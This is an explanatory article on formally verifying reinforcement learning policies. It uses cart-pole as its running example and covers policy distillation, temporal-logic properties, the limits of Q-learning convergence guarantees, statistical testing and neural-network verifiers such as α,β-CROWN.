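# Simplifying and Formally Verifying Reinforcement Learning Policies in Continuous Environments

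## Policies, environments and what it means to verify one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the program receives a numerical reward, and it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward in total. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the environment can be in. In robotics or driving, those states consist of positions, speeds and forces, which vary continuously, and a wrong action can do real damage. Formally verifying a policy means proving mathematically that it meets a precise requirement in every case the requirement covers.

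Most such policies are neural networks, and proofs about neural networks take a lot of computation. Researchers therefore often distill the network into a simpler policy, such as a small decision tree trained to behave like it, and verify the simpler policy. That proof does not cover the original network, so anyone who means to run the network needs a further argument connecting the two policies, which has been hard to supply.

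### Cart-pole as a Markov decision process

The standard small example is cart-pole. A cart runs along a frictionless track, with a pole attached to its top by a hinge that has no motor. The controller has to keep the pole upright using only left and right pushes on the cart. Four numbers fully describe the system: the cart's position x and speed v, and the pole's angle θ and angular speed ω.

Most researchers use the version of *Cart Pole* in Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments. Each episode, or run from start to finish, begins with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. The controller receives a reward of 1 for every step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12° from vertical, when the cart's centre passes 2.4 metres from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps (200 in the older version). Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, according to the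 simulator constants on Docs.rs, so 200 steps take four seconds.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of such an environment. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The cart-pole state must therefore include speeds as well as positions, because a pole leaning 3° and swinging back up has a different future from one leaning 3° and falling. Cart-pole is deterministic, so each state-action pair has exactly one successor, written f(s, a).

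A policy π gives an action π(s) for each state, or more generally a probability for each action. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 0.13 as much as an immediate one, and the total return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 if the pole never falls. Published cart-pole scores are mostly undiscounted step counts, so a perfect score is 500 (or 200). Training increases the expected return, which is the average return over start states and any other randomness.

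The stationary distribution of a policy is the share of time the system spends in each region of the state space when the policy runs for a very long time, with a fresh start after every episode. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) defines it as the limit, as t grows, of the probability of being in each state after t steps. The paper requires this limit to be the same from every starting state, which holds for any process that runs in episodes. A competent cart-pole policy keeps the pole close to upright nearly all the time, so its average error over the stationary distribution can be tiny even if it does the wrong thing in every state where the pole is about to fall.

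### From tables to networks

If an environment has a few hundred states, a program can store the best action for each in a table, but cart-pole has infinitely many states. One remedy is to divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state. *Q-learning with Look-up Table and Recurrent Neural Networks as a Controller* does this with 162 cells, but notes that a table suits only small problems. All states in a cell get the same action, even if they lead to very different outcomes. Smaller cells help, but dividing each of cart-pole's four variables into 100 intervals already produces 100 million cells, and every further variable multiplies that number by 100.

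Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function that takes in the state and outputs a score for each action, using many weights adjusted during training. The network gives an action in every state, including those that never came up during training, which makes it useful but also hard to verify. The cart-pole network in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) has three layers of 64 units and uses 8,770 weights to choose between left and right. Nobody can tell from reading those weights what the policy does in a particular region of the state space, and most theorems about convergence in the limit do not apply to such networks.

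### Testing and proving

The usual way to judge a policy is by its average return over many runs. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show in *VESPA* that this can miss failures. They selected six decision-tree policies for cart-pole, all with near-perfect scores, and tried to prove that each would keep the pole and cart within limits for 200 steps from every permitted start. All six proofs failed, one of them getting no further than 27 steps. A failed proof does not by itself show that a policy is unsafe, but for two of the trees they also found runs that broke the limits. One of those two failed from only 12 of 100 million random start states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

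Short tests also miss slow failures. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) reports that many cart-pole networks with perfect reward in training become unstable when the simulation runs longer.

Verification needs a model of the environment, a property, and an argument that covers every start state and every course of events the model allows. It can cover infinitely many states because it works on whole sets of them. Take the set S₀ of all permitted starts, which for cart-pole is a small four-dimensional box. Split it wherever the policy switches from left to right, so that each piece has a single action, and move every piece forward one step according to the physics. Repeating this gives the set of states the system can be in after each step:

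Sₜ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s ∈ Sₜ }

If none of the sets up to step 200 contains a forbidden state, the policy is safe for 200 steps. The exact sets soon become unwieldy, so verifiers enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. Each box is an over-approximation, which means it contains every state the system can reach at that step and perhaps some that it cannot. A "safe" verdict is therefore still a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm because the forbidden states in the box may all be unreachable.

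Another approach is to write the policy, the physics and the negation of the property as one formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical and arithmetical formula or proves that none exist. As *OVERT* (2021) explains, the property holds if this formula has no solution. Any solution is a counterexample, a concrete run in which the property fails.

Statistical guarantees fall between testing and proof. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) examines a neural cart-pole controller over 228 steps with conformal prediction, a method that uses a sample of runs to compute a bound that a new run will respect with a chosen probability. Such a bound is more useful than an average score, but unlike a proof over all start states, it still allows for failures from start states as rare as 12 in 100 million.

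### Three properties of cart-pole

A property is a statement about behaviour precise enough to prove or refute. The simplest kind concerns one decision. For example: whenever the cart is near the middle and moving slowly, and the pole leans to the right and is still swinging right, the policy pushes right. In symbols, with X for the set of such states:

X = { |x| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 0.5, 6° ≤ θ ≤ 12°, 0 ≤ ω ≤ 1 }

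for all s ∈ X: π(s) = right

This is a single-step property. It does not depend on the physics of the cart, so a verifier needs only the policy. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the general form, in which a property consists of a set of inputs and a set of unacceptable outputs, and a policy violates it if any of those inputs produces an unacceptable output. Robustness to sensor noise fits the same form and requires the action to stay the same for all states within a small distance of a given state.

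Good single decisions do not add up to good behaviour, however. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every single step and still become unsafe as small errors compound. To catch this, a verifier has to examine the closed loop, in which policy and environment run together and each action changes the next state the policy sees: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)). Properties of the closed loop over time are multi-step properties. The central one for cart-pole is that, from every permitted start, the pole stays up and the cart stays on the track for 200 steps:

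S₀ = [−0.05, 0.05]⁴, Safe = { |x| ≤ 2.4 and |θ| ≤ 12° }

for all s₀ ∈ S₀ and all t ≤ 200: sₜ ∈ Safe

The choice of 200 steps matters a good deal here. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) states its cart-pole property for all time, "the pole never falls below a certain height", but proves it only for the first ten steps, a fifth of a second. All six trees in the study by König and colleagues also pass at ten steps, including the two with known failures later on. By contrast, for a start with the cart at the centre and the pole vertical, *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) proves that one network keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, and refutes every bound it tries for another. That start is much narrower than the full box S₀.

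When chance enters, certainty may be too much to ask, and the natural property is a bound on the probability of failure:

for all s₀ ∈ S₀: Pr(failure within k steps, starting from s₀) ≤ p

In Bacci and Parker's cart-pole study, the randomness comes from faulty hardware that makes the cart execute an action twice with probability 0.2. They used a horizon of k = 7 steps, or 0.14 seconds, which was about the limit of their method in 2020.

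The words "for all s₀" make this a worst-case bound, which is easily confused with a bound on the average over starts. The tree that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts shows the difference. The tree and the physics are both deterministic, so any given start either always leads to failure or never does. The tree's failure probability is therefore about 0.00000012 averaged over starts, but 1 in the worst case. A specification has to state which of the two it bounds.

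### Labels, "reach" and "avoid until"

Most properties depend on only a few facts about a state, such as whether the pole has fallen. A labelling function assigns to each state the facts that are true in it. For cart-pole, two labels are enough to express many properties: *fail* for any state outside Safe, and *home* for any state with the cart within 0.1 metres of the middle.

Temporal logic combines such labels into statements about whole runs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains its main operators, three of which matter here. "Eventually" (◇) requires something to hold now or at some later step, "always" (□) requires it to hold now and at every later step, and "until" (U) requires one thing to hold at every step before another comes true.

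The "reach" property ◇ *home* holds if the cart gets to the middle at some point. A run in which the pole falls and the cart then rolls to the middle satisfies it, though such a run is usually unwanted. The "avoid until" property ¬*fail* U *home* excludes these runs. It holds if some step i has the label *home* and no step before i has the label *fail*. It doesn't constrain later steps, so the pole may fall one step after the cart arrives. The 200-step safety property is the negation of a "reach" property, since staying safe for 200 steps means not reaching *fail* within 200 steps. A method that computes the probability of reaching a label can therefore also compute the probability of staying safe.

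Delgrange and colleagues also apply the discount factor to events, so that reaching a label at step t counts for γᵗ instead of 1. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the ordinary probability, but at γ = 0.99 the two still differ greatly for late events. A fall that is certain to happen at step 200 has a discounted value of only 0.13.

Labels also let us change the model without changing the formula. A formula that mentions only *fail* and *home* applies both to the real cart and to a finite model of it with a few hundred states, provided that each real state has the same labels as the model state that represents it.

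### The order of work

Verification begins with specifying the property to be proved. The set of starting states, the number of steps, and whether a probability is a worst case or an average are the easiest choices to leave vague, but they determine how useful the proof is.

The next decision is whether to simplify at all. Verifying the original network gives a result about the policy that will actually run. But even single-step verification is NP-hard for common network types, which in practice means that the worst cases take time exponential in the size of the network. Simplification can turn the policy into a tree or a short program, and it can turn the environment into a finite model.

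Verification can end in a proof, a counterexample or, quite often, neither. When König and colleagues retrained their cart-pole trees on the failures the verifier had found, 40 of 48 runs stopped because the verifier ran out of memory. In such cases, the proof covers fewer steps than intended.

The last question is how far the result holds for the real system. After distillation, this includes whether a result proved for the distilled policy also holds for the original, since the two can have different faults. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a toy version of the video game Pong into a tree with 31 nodes. The tree played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample: from some starting positions close to the side of the screen, the tree moves the paddle back and forth and can let the ball through. The original network did not have this fault, but they add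 that there was no way of knowing whether it had others.

Even a high rate of agreement between a network and the tree distilled from it may give no useful bound on the network's failure probability. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled policies for small teams of simulated drones into trees that chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. The tree and network produce the same run until they first disagree, so with a 2.1% chance of disagreement per step over 200 steps, the network's failure probability can exceed the tree's by at most 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. This bound is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. Limiting the difference to one percentage point would require agreement on 99.995% of steps. Farooq and Iqbal fell back on simulating the original networks, which collided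 in 0.2% of episodes, compared with the 0.3% computed for the trees. This result is reassuring, but simulation does not formally verify the networks.

Engineers can avoid this gap by running the distilled policy itself. Whichever policy they run, the model used in the proof still differs from the real machine. For instance, the ten-step cart-pole proof by Bastani and colleagues uses a linear approximation of the physics that is accurate only while the pole is close to upright.

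## Why convergence in the limit does not make a policy safe

Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to find the best policy if they train forever. The best-known proof is for Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each state and corrects its estimates from experience. A computer has checked a proof of one version of this theorem. But a policy from an algorithm with this guarantee can still crash more often than its users can accept.

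### The theorem for Q-learning

The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting in the best possible way from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q*(s′, b)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Anyone who knows Q* can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state, which is called the greedy policy. Q-learning estimates Q* without knowing the transition probabilities P. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state-action pair. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it changes one entry:

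Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is a new estimate, based on the latest step, minus the old one. The step size α sets the fraction of that difference that the update adds to the old estimate. Suppose an entry is 50, the reward is 1 and the best value in the next state is 60. With γ = 0.99 the new estimate is 60.4, and with α = 0.1 the entry moves from 50 to 51.04.

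Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to Q*(s, a) with probability 1. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes α₁, α₂, … at successive visits to each pair must also satisfy two conditions:

Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞

The first condition keeps the steps large enough to correct a starting error of any size. The second makes them shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … meets both conditions, but a constant step size violates the second.

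*Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) weakened some of these assumptions. Rewards may be unbounded if their variance is finite, and the learner may choose what to explore based on past experience, which the 1992 proof had implicitly excluded. The learner must still try every state-action pair infinitely often.

### Why the estimates converge

Let F(Q) be the table that results from putting the current estimates into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The largest error in the table then shrinks by at least the factor γ:

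max |F(Q) − Q*| ≤ γ max |Q − Q*|

This holds because the rewards cancel, and the maxima of two lists differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries. If γ = 0.9 and every entry of Q is within 10 of its true value, every entry of F(Q) is within 9 of its true value.

A Q-learning update moves one entry of Q part of the way towards the corresponding entry of F(Q), plus noise that averages zero. Tsitsiklis shows that if all errors stay below some bound D, then after enough updates the noise has nearly averaged out and all errors stay below a smaller bound, slightly above γD. Repeating the argument drives the bound to zero. The argument requires that every entry keep being updated, since an entry that is no longer updated keeps its error, which can spread to other entries through the maximum. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming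 Algorithms*, give a short proof that also relies on the noise averaging out and F shrinking the errors.

Watkins and Dayan used a card game to prove that Q-learning converges. Each step of experience goes on a card, and the cards form a stack with the latest on top. To simulate action a in state s, a player goes down the stack looking for cards with that state and action, and accepts each with probability equal to its step size. The first card accepted gives the reward and the next state, and play continues with the cards below it. After n steps of learning, the Q-table contains the exact optimal values for the game with n cards. As the stack grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach Q*.

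Convergence proofs in this field are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, mentions a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum retracts one of its main results, and a textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first. Zhang therefore wrote a proof of Q-learning's convergence in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof covers finite environments, a fixed exploration policy that keeps returning to every state-action pair, and step sizes 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1, where t counts all steps taken so far. It doesn't cover rates of convergence or exploration policies that change during learning. The check establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the conclusion only describes behavior in the limit.

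### The policy at the step where training stops

Training always stops after finitely many steps, and a learner that converges in the limit can still be far from that limit then. The smallest example has one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. The estimate starts at 0, and the step sizes are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, which satisfy the theorem's conditions. There is no noise, and the nth update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.01/(n + 1). After a million updates, the estimate is only about 12.5. Halving the initial error takes around 10³⁰ updates, which would take tens of trillions of years at a billion updates per second.

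Larger steps reduce the error much faster. With step sizes 1/(t + 2)^0.7, which Zhang's theorem allows, the same error halves after about 30,000 updates. However, larger steps average out noise more slowly when rewards or transitions are random.

Finite-time bounds describe this trade-off. For Q-learning with a table and step sizes α/(t + t₀), Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*, prove a bound of the form

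E[ max |Q_t − Q*|² ] ≤ C₁ E₀ / (t + t₀)^(cα) + C₂ ln(t + t₀) / (t + t₀)^min(1, cα)

where E₀ is the largest squared error at the start. The first term is what remains of that error and the second comes from noise. The bound holds only after some number of steps that the theorem doesn't specify, and the constants C₁, C₂ and c depend on the problem. In the one-state example c can be no more than 0.02. To get a number for a particular training run, one would have to work out all of these constants for an environment that Q-learning treats as unknown.

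Even if we know the error in the table, we can infer little about falls. If every entry is within ε of Q*, the greedy policy loses at most 2ε per step relative to the best action, and so at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a maximum return of 100 requires ε ≤ 0.005. But a fall at step 200 of cart-pole reduces the discounted return by only about 13.4, so a policy within 1 of the maximum can still have a 7% chance of falling at that step.

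According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the number of samples Q-learning needs grows faster with the horizon than it does for methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them. Larger tables also need more updates. The cart-pole table with 100 million cells has 200 million entries, one for each pair of cell and action. If each entry needed 30,000 updates, the total would be 6 trillion, or about 3,800 years of cart-pole time at 50 steps per second.

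### The best return can break a safety limit

Even if training ran forever and found Q* exactly, the greedy policy would maximise expected return, which may conflict with the property its users care about.

Take a delivery vehicle with two routes and a requirement that at most 1% of trips end in a crash. The short route pays 10 on arrival but has a crash probability of 0.02, and a crash costs 100. The safe route always pays 7 and never leads to a crash. The expected returns are:

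short route: 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8

safe route: 7

A learner that converges exactly takes the short route, which has twice the permitted crash rate. More training cannot help, because the learner has already found the optimal policy for its rewards.

If the penalty for a crash is 150, the short route is worth 9.8 − 3 = 6.8 and the learner switches to the safe one. The two routes are equally good at a penalty of 140, but that threshold depends on the other numbers in the example. If the short route's crash probability were 0.011, still above the 1% limit, the penalty would have to exceed 262 to make the safe route better. Whether a given penalty keeps the crash rate below 1% therefore depends on probabilities that the designer usually doesn't know in advance. A very large penalty would lead the learner to choose the safe route in both cases, but it can also make a learner reject routes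 whose crash probability is well within the limit.

Constrained reinforcement learning is the best reply to this problem. It keeps the crash limit separate from the reward:

maximise expected return, subject to Pr(crash) ≤ 0.01

The solution in the example is to take the short route on half of all trips, chosen at random. This gives a crash probability of exactly 1% and an expected return of 7.4, compared with 7 for always taking the safe route. The 1% limit holds on average over trips, but each trip on the short route still has a 2% chance of a crash. If no single trip may have a crash probability above 1%, the designer has to write the constraint that way, which leaves only the safe route.

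Many constrained algorithms subtract an adjustable penalty λ from the reward whenever the agent crashes. They raise λ while the crash rate is above the limit and lower it while the rate is below. Here the two routes become equally good at λ = 40, which brings the total penalty for a crash to 140. The greedy policy always takes the short route when λ is below 40 and never takes it when λ is above 40. As λ moves back and forth around 40, the average crash rate over training can approach 1%. But the final policy has a crash rate of either 2% or 0, so an engineer who keeps only that policy can easily get the wrong one.

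Constrained learning corrects the objective, but the learner still has to estimate the crash rate from finitely many runs and can exceed the crash limit while it is learning. Constrained algorithms also often discount crashes as well as rewards, and a 1% limit on the discounted total then allows more than 1% of runs to end in a crash.

### Learning requires visits to dangerous states

A Q-learner finds out that the short route is dangerous by crashing on it. A thousand trips produce about 20 crashes, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely many times. They call this the theorem's most important condition and acknowledge that it may seem strong, but add that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker one. A learner that stops trying an action after ten bad results may reject a good action because of bad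 luck.

Zhang's version has the same requirement in a different form. The exploration policy must be able to reach every state-action pair from every other, including normal driving from a crash. This is easy in a simulator, where a program can reset the vehicle, but a wrecked vehicle on a real road can't resume normal driving by itself.

Exploration can also change which action is best. *Convergence of On-Policy RL Algorithms* gives a small example in which a learner chooses between left and right. Right is better for an agent that never explores, but left is better for one that does, because exploration sometimes makes it take a penalized action later on. Q-learning estimates values for an agent that carries out the best action every time, so it would learn to go right. A deployed machine that sometimes slips or executes a wrong command faces the same danger as an exploring agent, even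 though exploration has ended.

Shielding is one way to avoid crashes during training. A separate component blocks actions that could lead to a forbidden state. Delgrange and colleagues point out that shielding and similar methods require a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment before learning starts. If the model is correct, the learner never has to try the blocked actions, and the convergence theorem applies to the smaller decision problem without them. The result is safe because of the model and the shield, and would be safe even if learning never converged.

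### Function approximation can make learning diverge

The theorem applies only when the estimates are stored in a table. Function approximation replaces the table with a neural network or a simpler function, in which each weight affects the estimates for many states. An update for one state then changes the estimates for others, and the argument that errors shrink no longer holds.

Two states are enough to show this. All rewards are 0, so the true values are 0. The learner has a single weight w and estimates the value of state A as w and the value of state B as 2w. The correct weight, w = 0, is available to it. There is only one action, which leads from A to B. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, an update in A changes the weight to

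w + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098 w

Each update raises A's estimate toward B's but raises B's by twice as much, so the gap between them grows. If the learner starts with w = 1 and updates only in A, the weight exceeds 11,000 after 100 updates and keeps growing.

Now let B lead back to A, and let the learner update in B as well. For a linear function like this one, each update also gets multiplied by the state's coefficient, which is 2 for B. An update in B therefore changes the weight to

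w + 0.1 × 2 × (0.99 × w − 2w) = 0.798 w

One update in each state multiplies the weight by 1.098 × 0.798 = 0.876, and repeating these updates brings it toward 0. But if the learner updates three times in A for every update in B, the factor is about 1.056 and the weight diverges again. Convergence therefore depends on how often each state appears in the training data.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, turned this observation into a theorem about temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy using updates like those above. They proved that with linear functions it converges with probability 1 if the learner updates along actual runs of the policy, so that each state appears as often as the policy visits it. Under suitable technical conditions, the result also covers infinite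 state spaces. If the states come from another distribution, learning can diverge, as Baird (1995) had already shown with a well-known counterexample in *Residual Algorithms*.

The theorem also limits the error of the final estimate, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, state in a shorter version of the work:

error of the limit ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × error of the best linear estimate

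Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the crash penalty λ, that determines how far each temporal-difference error also corrects the estimates for earlier states. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 when λ = 0, as in the two-state example. It falls to 1 when λ = 1. Both errors are root-mean-square averages over the policy's stationary distribution, so rarely visited states contribute little to them. An error of 100 in a region that the policy visits on one step in a million adds at most 0.1 to either average.

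Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed an example with a nonlinear function in which both the weights and the value estimates diverge, even though the learner follows actual runs. They described the function as somewhat contrived and presented the example as a reason for caution about nonlinear functions, not a reason to rule them out. They left open whether neural networks could diverge in the same way, so their results do not establish whether deep reinforcement learning converges.

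Learning a good policy is harder than evaluating a fixed one, because the policy changes with the estimates. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* refers to known counterexamples in which learning diverges or alternates between the best and the worst possible policy, even with unlimited training time. *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (Fairbank and Alonso) gives examples in which a learner that always follows the greedy policy diverges.

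Other results are more favourable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon proved that the weights of two popular algorithms always end up in a bounded region, although they may oscillate inside it. One of these algorithms was the basis of the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Liu and colleagues extended work from 2024 to show that the weights of ordinary Q-learning with linear functions also end up in a bounded region, given a suitable exploration policy. They were the first to prove how fast this happens. Their exploration policy gives every action some probability and becomes less sensitive to differences between estimates as the weights grow.

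Confining the weights to a bounded region does not rule out any greedy policy. Multiplying all the weights of a linear function by 0.001 multiplies all its estimates by 0.001 and leaves the order of the actions unchanged. Every greedy policy that the function can represent, including the worst, can therefore be produced by arbitrarily small weights. The theorem usefully rules out runaway weights, but it doesn't narrow down what the resulting policy does.

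Proving stronger convergence results requires stronger assumptions. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2026), which Melo and colleagues first published in 2008, gives conditions under which linear Q-learning converges to a single set of weights even in a continuous state space. Liu and colleagues classify this analysis as assuming a near-optimal exploration policy, which is roughly what the learner is supposed to find. They also compare four analyses of Q-learning with neural networks, from 2020 to 2023. All four change the algorithm, for example by forcing the weights back into a fixed region after each update or by computing targets from an older copy of the network.

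### The environment can change after training

The Q-learning theorem applies to the environment that generated the training data. Suppose the delivery vehicle trained only in dry weather, when the short route has a crash probability of 0.005. The route is worth 9.95 − 0.5 = 9.45 and meets the 1% limit, so even a constrained learner correctly chooses it over the safe route. On icy roads the crash probability rises to 0.05 and the value drops to 4.5. If the state doesn't include the weather, the policy will keep taking the short route and crash at five times the permitted rate.

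In a closed loop, the effects of such changes can accumulate. Marzari and colleagues emphasise that a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. A slightly heavier pole slightly changes the angles, which changes the pushes and may eventually take the system into states that were rare in training. Running the policy for longer can be enough, as with the cart-pole networks that became unstable despite perfect rewards in training.

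Engineers often respond by varying masses, friction and delays at random during training. The policy then learns to do well on average across these variations, which usually makes it more robust. But a policy that does well on average can still fail for some combinations of mass and friction, and the real machine may lie outside the simulated range.

### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Testing the finished policy avoids several of these problems, since it doesn't matter to a test how the policy was trained. The difficulty is the number of runs. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, n must be large enough that a policy with p = 0.000001 would pass at most 5% of the time:

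(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000

About 3 million runs without a failure are needed. In general the number is close to 3/p, so showing that a policy is ten times safer takes ten times as many runs. If one run fails, the total required rises to about 4.7 million. If each run on a physical robot takes a minute, 3 million runs take 5.7 years of continuous operation.

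Any change to the policy restarts the count of test runs, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. A team that tests many policies and reports only the successful test will also overstate its confidence. If it tests 20 policies that each have a failure rate of exactly one in a million runs, on average one of them will pass by luck.

The result also depends on how the tester chooses the start states. The cart-pole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million random starts would have about a 70% chance of passing 3 million runs, and a pass would be correct, since the tree's average failure rate is below one in a million. Finding at least one of its bad starts with 95% probability would take about 25 million runs. A simulator can do that many cart-pole runs with modest computation, but it measures the failure rate of the simulated cart.

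## Deciding whether to simplify: verifying the network as it stands

A proof about a simplified policy covers only that policy, which may also perform worse than the original, so it makes sense to find out first whether a verifier can handle the original network. A verifier can usually check a property of a single decision if the network is small, and sometimes even if the network has millions of weights. Whether it can verify the closed loop depends largely on the number of steps. Cart-pole is one of the harder cases because the policy makes 50 decisions per second.

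### Searching for a violating input

Many policy networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs max(0, x), so it is either off (x is negative and the output is 0) or on (the output equals x). Once a solver has fixed which units are on, the network is a linear function, and searching for an input that violates the property becomes a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly.

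An SMT solver tries combinations of on and off and discards those that lead to a contradiction. A mixed-integer solver represents each choice by a variable z that is 0 or 1. If the sum x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u z, y ≤ x − l (1 − z)

These inequalities force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. To check that a cart-pole policy pushes right everywhere in a region X, the solver searches for a state in X where the score for left is at least as high as the score for right. If there is none, the property holds. Random simulation can also find violations, but Manganaris and colleagues note that this kind of search, called falsification, gives no guarantee when it finds nothing.

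Bacci and Parker's cart-pole network has 192 hidden units, which allows up to 2¹⁹² combinations of on and off units, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. In a small region most units are always on or always off, so a solver usually has far fewer combinations to consider. But some networks are constructed to be hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems from the main annual contest for verifiers that turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. Each network has a violating input exactly when its formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and there is no known polynomial-time method for doing that.

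### Propagating bounds through the layers

Bound propagation avoids the search. The verifier starts with an interval for each input, computes an interval for every unit in the first layer, uses these for the second layer, and so on up to the outputs. This takes little more work than running the network a few times, but the bounds can be very loose. The simplest example is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1]

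The true value of f(x) is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives a range of [0, 1] for ReLU(x), and so a range of [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] for f(x). It doesn't track that both ReLUs have the same input, so it includes impossible values such as −1, which would require the first ReLU to be 0 while the second is 1.

Linear bounds keep part of it. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line x/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

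f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

and in the same way f(x) ≥ −1/2, so the range is half as wide. The lower line could have had any slope between 0 and 1, but either extreme would have given only f(x) ≤ 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten the final bounds.

Splitting the input region removes the rest of the error. For x ≤ 0 both ReLUs are 0, and for x ≥ 0 both equal x, so linear bounds give exactly 0 in each half. Plain intervals need many more pieces. Even with [0, 1] cut into 100 parts, they still give bounds of −0.01 and 0.01.

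The verifier then compares the resulting output set with the set of unsafe outputs. Because the output set is an over-approximation, the policy is safe on the whole region if the two sets do not overlap. If the output set lies entirely inside the unsafe set, every input in the region violates the property. If they overlap only partly, the result is inconclusive. (Marzari and colleagues include only the test for violation in their formal definition, but a policy is not necessarily safe just because that test finds no violation.) For cart-pole, suppose the verifier bounds the score for right minus the score for left. A range of [0.2, 1.9] proves that the policy pushes right throughout the region, while [−0.3, 1.9] is inconclusive, so the region needs to be split again.

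Repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, settles small problems, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Cutting every input into 10 intervals gives 10,000 boxes for cart-pole, which has 4 state variables, and a trillion for a quadrotor drone with 12. Splitting on whether a unit is on or off depends less on the number of inputs, but each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Verifiers limit this growth by splitting only the pieces that remain inconclusive.

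The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how it represents its function. Ladner and colleagues include a set of problems made with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that more units switch on and off within the region. The rewritten network computes the same function but is harder to verify.

### What verifiers can decide

The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its regular track, with an average time limit of under two and a half minutes. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won the year before. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

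SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes because it does none. It searches for counterexamples by following gradients, then tries linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones, all without a graphics processor. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. A quick search is therefore a sensible first step for a new policy, since it finds many violations with little computation.

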